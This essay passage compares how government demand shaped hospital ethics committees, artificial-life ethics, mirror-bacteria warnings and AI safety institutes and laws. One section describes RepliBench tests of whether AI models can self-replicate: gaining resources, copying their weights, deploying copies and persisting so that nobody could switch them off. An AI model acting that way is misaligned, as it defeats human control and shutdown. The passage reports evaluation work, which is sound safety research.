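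Hospitals also came to want ethics committees because the alternatives looked worse. In 1983 the federal government issued rules that treated withholding care from severely disabled newborns as discrimination. Associations of doctors and hospitals sued, arguing that local review would work better than federal oversight, and won the following year. The President's Commission, a federal advisory body on medical ethics, had rejected routine court hearings as too slow, costly and public. It published a model bill for setting up committees but wanted more study before anyone made them compulsory.

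### From 4% to 60%?

Baker cites two figures as evidence of how quickly committees spread, 4.3% of hospitals having one in a 1983 survey and 60% in 1985, but the figures are not comparable.

The lower figure comes from a survey by the psychiatrist Stuart Youngner and colleagues, which the President's Commission published in *Hospital Ethics Committees*. They telephoned 602 hospitals and counted a committee only if it could take part in a decision about a particular patient before doctors made it. At first 25 hospitals seemed to have one, but the researchers struck out eight after checking with the people in charge. The remaining 17 hospitals all had more than 200 beds, and the 4.3% is the share among hospitals of that size. Since most American hospitals were smaller, the researchers put the national figure at about 1%.

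The 60% comes from a survey by a national society of patient representatives, which counted only the hospitals that replied. Heitman reports that the same society found 26% in 1983, which is the proper baseline for its 1985 figure.

| Survey | Hospitals counted | Share with a committee |
|---|---|---|
| President's Commission, 1982 | 400 with more than 200 beds | 4.3% |
| President's Commission, 1982 | Estimate for the whole country | About 1% |
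| Patient representatives' society, 1983 | Those that replied | 26% |
| Patient representatives' society, 1985 | Those that replied | 60% |

Even the rise from 26% to 60% in two years may be partly overstated, because hospitals with a committee were probably keener to reply. Heitman notes that the number of non-teaching hospitals with a committee fell by almost 10% between the two surveys, which is hard to reconcile with a general boom unless a different mix of hospitals answered the second time. The long-term growth is not in doubt, however. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) gives a figure of over 90% by the late 1990s.

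It is harder to say how much of this growth was due to official demand. Maryland, which passed a law in 1987 requiring hospitals to have committees, offers a rough test. Two years later, 55 of the 63 Maryland hospitals in a survey said they had one, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia, which had no such law. But 14 of 18 hospitals in Washington, D.C., had one without a law, so legal duty was not the only reason hospitals formed them. The strongest pressure came in January 1992, when the body that accredits American hospitals began to require an ethics committee or something similar. A hospital that lost its accreditation could also lose its Medicare payments, the federal money for treating older patients.

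Hospitals could meet the requirement without using their committees much. In the 1982 survey, each committee reviewed about one case a year. American Medical News (2008) describes a later survey in which 95% of general hospitals had or were starting an ethics consultation service, but the median service had handled three cases in the previous year. Hoffmann (1993), in *Evaluating Ethics Committees*, called the committees "largely unproven" and was surprised that courts and legislators had embraced them with so little evidence that they helped. Official demand gave bioethicists a lasting place in hospitals well before anyone had shown that their advice improved decisions about patients.

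### What artificial life offered officials

Artificial life never had a case like Quinlan's. In 2000, its leading researchers listed 14 open problems, the last of which was to establish ethical principles for the field. They worried about artificial organisms spreading through nature or the internet, about military and commercial uses, and about how people should treat new living things. They also noted that rules protected human and animal research subjects but not artificial ones, and thought that this might not matter yet. Their concerns were sensible, but no official had to decide anything about them by a deadline.

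A more recent paper, *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, argues that people who create artificial life may have special obligations to it, like those of a parent to a child. If so, governments may one day need advice on those obligations, but at present there is nobody for them to protect.

By the early 1990s computer viruses had already done millions of dollars of damage, and people at artificial life meetings discussed whether viruses were alive. Farmer and Belin, who had warned about self-reproducing weapons, had also listed nine properties of life, and viruses have several of them. They copy themselves, carry their own description and alter their surroundings, and one called Den Zuk found and overwrote another called Brain. But they have no real metabolism, because a computer uses about the same energy whether or not it is running a virus. They also didn't evolve by themselves, since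 programmers usually wrote the new variants.

After a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet in November 1988, DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The government needed computer security experts, who could find such programs and stop them. Whether a virus was alive made no difference to that work. Some security experts disliked calling viruses a form of life, because it might encourage careless people to write more of them.

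The wet branch of artificial life, which tries to build cells from chemicals, got closest to official bodies. From 2004 to 2008 the European Commission funded PACE, a project on artificial cells with some 13 partners. PACE held ethics workshops, including one with a speaker from an advisory panel of a British research council, and finished its ethical guidelines after a meeting in Venice in March 2008. ECCell, a later project on artificial cells, followed these guidelines. *Ethics and Social Responsibility*, ECCell's own account, says they had already been important in forming ethical guidelines for synthetic biology, the engineering of biological systems. It mentions contacts with German, Danish and Dutch bodies but names no rule that any of them adopted as a result.

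Bedau, Parke and colleagues (2009), in *Social and ethical checkpoints for bottom-up synthetic biology, or protocells*, went further and told officials what to do at each stage of protocell development. They define a protocell as a chemical system that people assemble from non-living materials and that feeds, reproduces and can evolve. They tied ten recommendations to six checkpoints, such as the creation of the first protocell and its survival outside a laboratory. For example, they recommended that safety mechanisms be designed before the first protocell was created and tested before protocells could survive outdoors. They also wanted 5% of protocell funding to go to studies of its ethical, legal and social effects.

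This advice was unusually careful, but it gave regulators almost nothing to do. Bedau and his co-authors wrote that the present risk was "negligible", no higher than in an undergraduate laboratory, and that special regulation was unnecessary until protocells were closer. They reported that many people expected the first protocells within five to ten years. None had been made when the ten years ended in 2019, so the recommendations that depended on a working protocell never applied.

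The White House sought advice on made-to-order organisms because Craig Venter's team had put a synthetic genome into a bacterium. President Obama asked his bioethics commission for a report, as its chair explains in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (Gutmann, 2011). The commission recommended "prudent vigilance" rather than a moratorium or complete freedom for researchers. Scientific American headlined its article *US report sets ground rules for artificial life*, but the commission was responding to synthetic biology, and its advisers were bioethicists. Artificial life's own ethical work got a hearing and some European money, but seems to have produced no binding rule anywhere.

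### A warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but organisms mostly use just one. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, which could then cause fatal infections in people and spread through many species of animals and plants.

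The Congressional Research Service published *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, in January, within two months of the warning. It described the call for a moratorium and raised the question of whether laboratories needed more oversight. It also noted that the National Science Foundation had given two universities almost $4 million in 2019 to work towards building mirror cells and deploying them safely. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop that discussed the scientists' concerns, and ORF Middle East lists the UK Government Office for Science among the hosts of other meetings. According to the news site ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders said they would not pay for such work.

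Mirror bacteria have drawn government attention even though they don't exist, which suggests that artificial life didn't fail with governments simply because its organisms don't exist. The Congressional Research Service reported estimates that mirror bacteria were more than ten years away, and that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. The first step would be to build an ordinary cell from non-living materials, which the wet branch of artificial life has been trying to do all along.

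The mirror-life warning worked better than the protocell checkpoints because it described a particular organism, a way for it to kill people and a decision that officials and funders could make immediately. It also came from credible people. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it. Some other researchers thought it unwise to raise an alarm so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was possible or documented a threat from it.

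Government attention to mirror biology has so far produced more meetings than rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* (2025) asked forecasters whether any of those governments would bring the research under its controls on dangerous biology by the end of 2030. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was still recommending starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments to prepare for stronger government action.

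Even after a complete success, governments would want experts on immunity and biosecurity to explain the danger, and inspectors to enforce a ban. But they would want the people who build cells to avoid building the dangerous one, so artificial life could matter to policy and still get fewer jobs out of it.

### A government institute that tests models

Governments now employ some AI safety researchers, as well as taking advice from them. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had started earlier that year. The institute's staff test whether advanced models can act without human control, carry out cyberattacks or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They also test how easily users can get around a model's safeguards.

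One of these tests grew out of an older worry in AI safety, that an AI might copy itself to other computers so that nobody could switch it off. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group that later became METR tested whether the model could acquire money and make copies of itself, and found that it could not do so effectively. Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the British institute, built a larger set of tests called *RepliBench*. It divides self-copying into four parts: getting resources, taking a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on another computer and keeping it running there.

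These four parts contained 20 groups of tasks. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of them when it had ten attempts at each task. It could write programs that spread themselves, for instance, but had trouble with identity checks when it tried to buy computing power. Black and colleagues judged that none of the models was yet a credible threat, but that they were improving quickly. Those models are now old, so the study is more useful for its method than as a description of today's risk.

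Ray ran Tierra's organisms on a simulated computer so that they wouldn't spread to other people's machines. Thirty-five years later, a government was paying people to test whether commercial software could copy itself onto real computers. Artificial life researchers had raised the problem of self-copying software early, but AI safety researchers got the job of measuring it.

The institute can't require anything of a company. It tests models before release because companies have agreed to let it, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give METR access. A developer could refuse, or give the institute too little time to test properly.

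### A law that requires evaluations

The European Union's AI Act does impose duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to evaluate each model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

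The Act's preamble lists risks that come directly from AI safety research, including models that replicate themselves and models that are hard to control because they are not aligned with what people intend. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that spells out the Act's general duties in detail. Companies that sign the code must always consider four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

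They must also write a safety framework. METR's researchers proposed the idea in 2023, suggesting that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities would call for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish something similar. The code then made a framework one of the main commitments for companies that sign.

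Bedau and his co-authors proposed much the same thing for protocells in 2009, with checkpoints in place of dangerous abilities. The event their scheme was meant for didn't happen, whereas AI developers keep getting closer to the abilities that would trigger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a weapon. Decisions like that depend on tests that someone has to run again for each new model.

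The code could also create steady work for outsiders. Companies that sign it normally have to bring in independent evaluators, unless they have searched and can't find qualified ones. That exception is a loophole, but it also suggests that the drafters expected evaluators to be scarce. Hospitals were in a similar position when they had to staff their ethics committees.

But signing is voluntary, and a company can try another way of showing that it obeys the Act. Regulators will also have to judge whether a company's tests were any good. If they can't, companies could satisfy the law with evaluations that are rarely used, like the median hospital's ethics service.

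### When the name changes

Governments can also change what they want. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said in a press release that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This excluded studies of bias, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini had argued belong to AI safety as fully as studies of superintelligence do.

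The change in Britain was smaller than it might sound. The institute had always worked mainly on severe risks, and it went on to fund alignment research and publish criticism by Summerfield and his colleagues of evidence on scheming. It had also survived the 2024 change from a Conservative to a Labour government.

The United States made a deeper change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff would still test models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with companies, but the department also asked them to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security".

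On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out in its briefing on mirror life, that order was also the basis for a federal scheme to screen purchases of synthetic DNA. Biosecurity researchers could therefore lose a safeguard because of a dispute about AI.

In November 2026 the main governments were still far from agreement on AI safety. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a new agreement called the Paris Call on 9 November, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each signatory free to refuse a test it considers inappropriate. The Paris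 Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

Ten days later, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026). On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). Guterres can't impose such a framework, and it would have little effect on the leading American companies if their own government stayed out.

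### Does official demand protect a field?

American bioethics has had both kinds of official support. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues produced ten reports between 2009 and 2017. It closed when Obama left office, and the next administration didn't appoint another. Hospital ethics committees carried on because hospitals still needed accreditation. Bioethicists' jobs were safer when they depended on a routine requirement than when they depended on a president's interest.

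By that comparison, AI safety's position is strongest in Europe, where the duty to evaluate models is set by a statute that would take years to repeal. The British institute is less secure because ministers could close it or give it other work. The American centre is the least secure. In September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*), and within two months he was talking about managing the technology's dangers. A five-year research programme can't keep up with changes like that.

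Governments can give a field secure jobs without giving it scientific standing. Officials can make a hospital consult an ethicist, but they can't make doctors think the advice is good. Governments may even do a field some harm by asking mainly for results that are easy to use. A minister can act on a test that shows whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but has much less use for a theorem about agents. If public money follows ministers' needs, AI safety could become very good at testing for known dangers while fewer people look for unknown ones.

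Political demand could also make AI safety partisan. If voters come to associate the field with one party, the other party will have a reason to dismiss its findings, however careful the experiments are. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing their methods and letting critics rerun the tests. Artificial life researchers have never faced this risk, because no party has taken a position on simulations such as Tierra.
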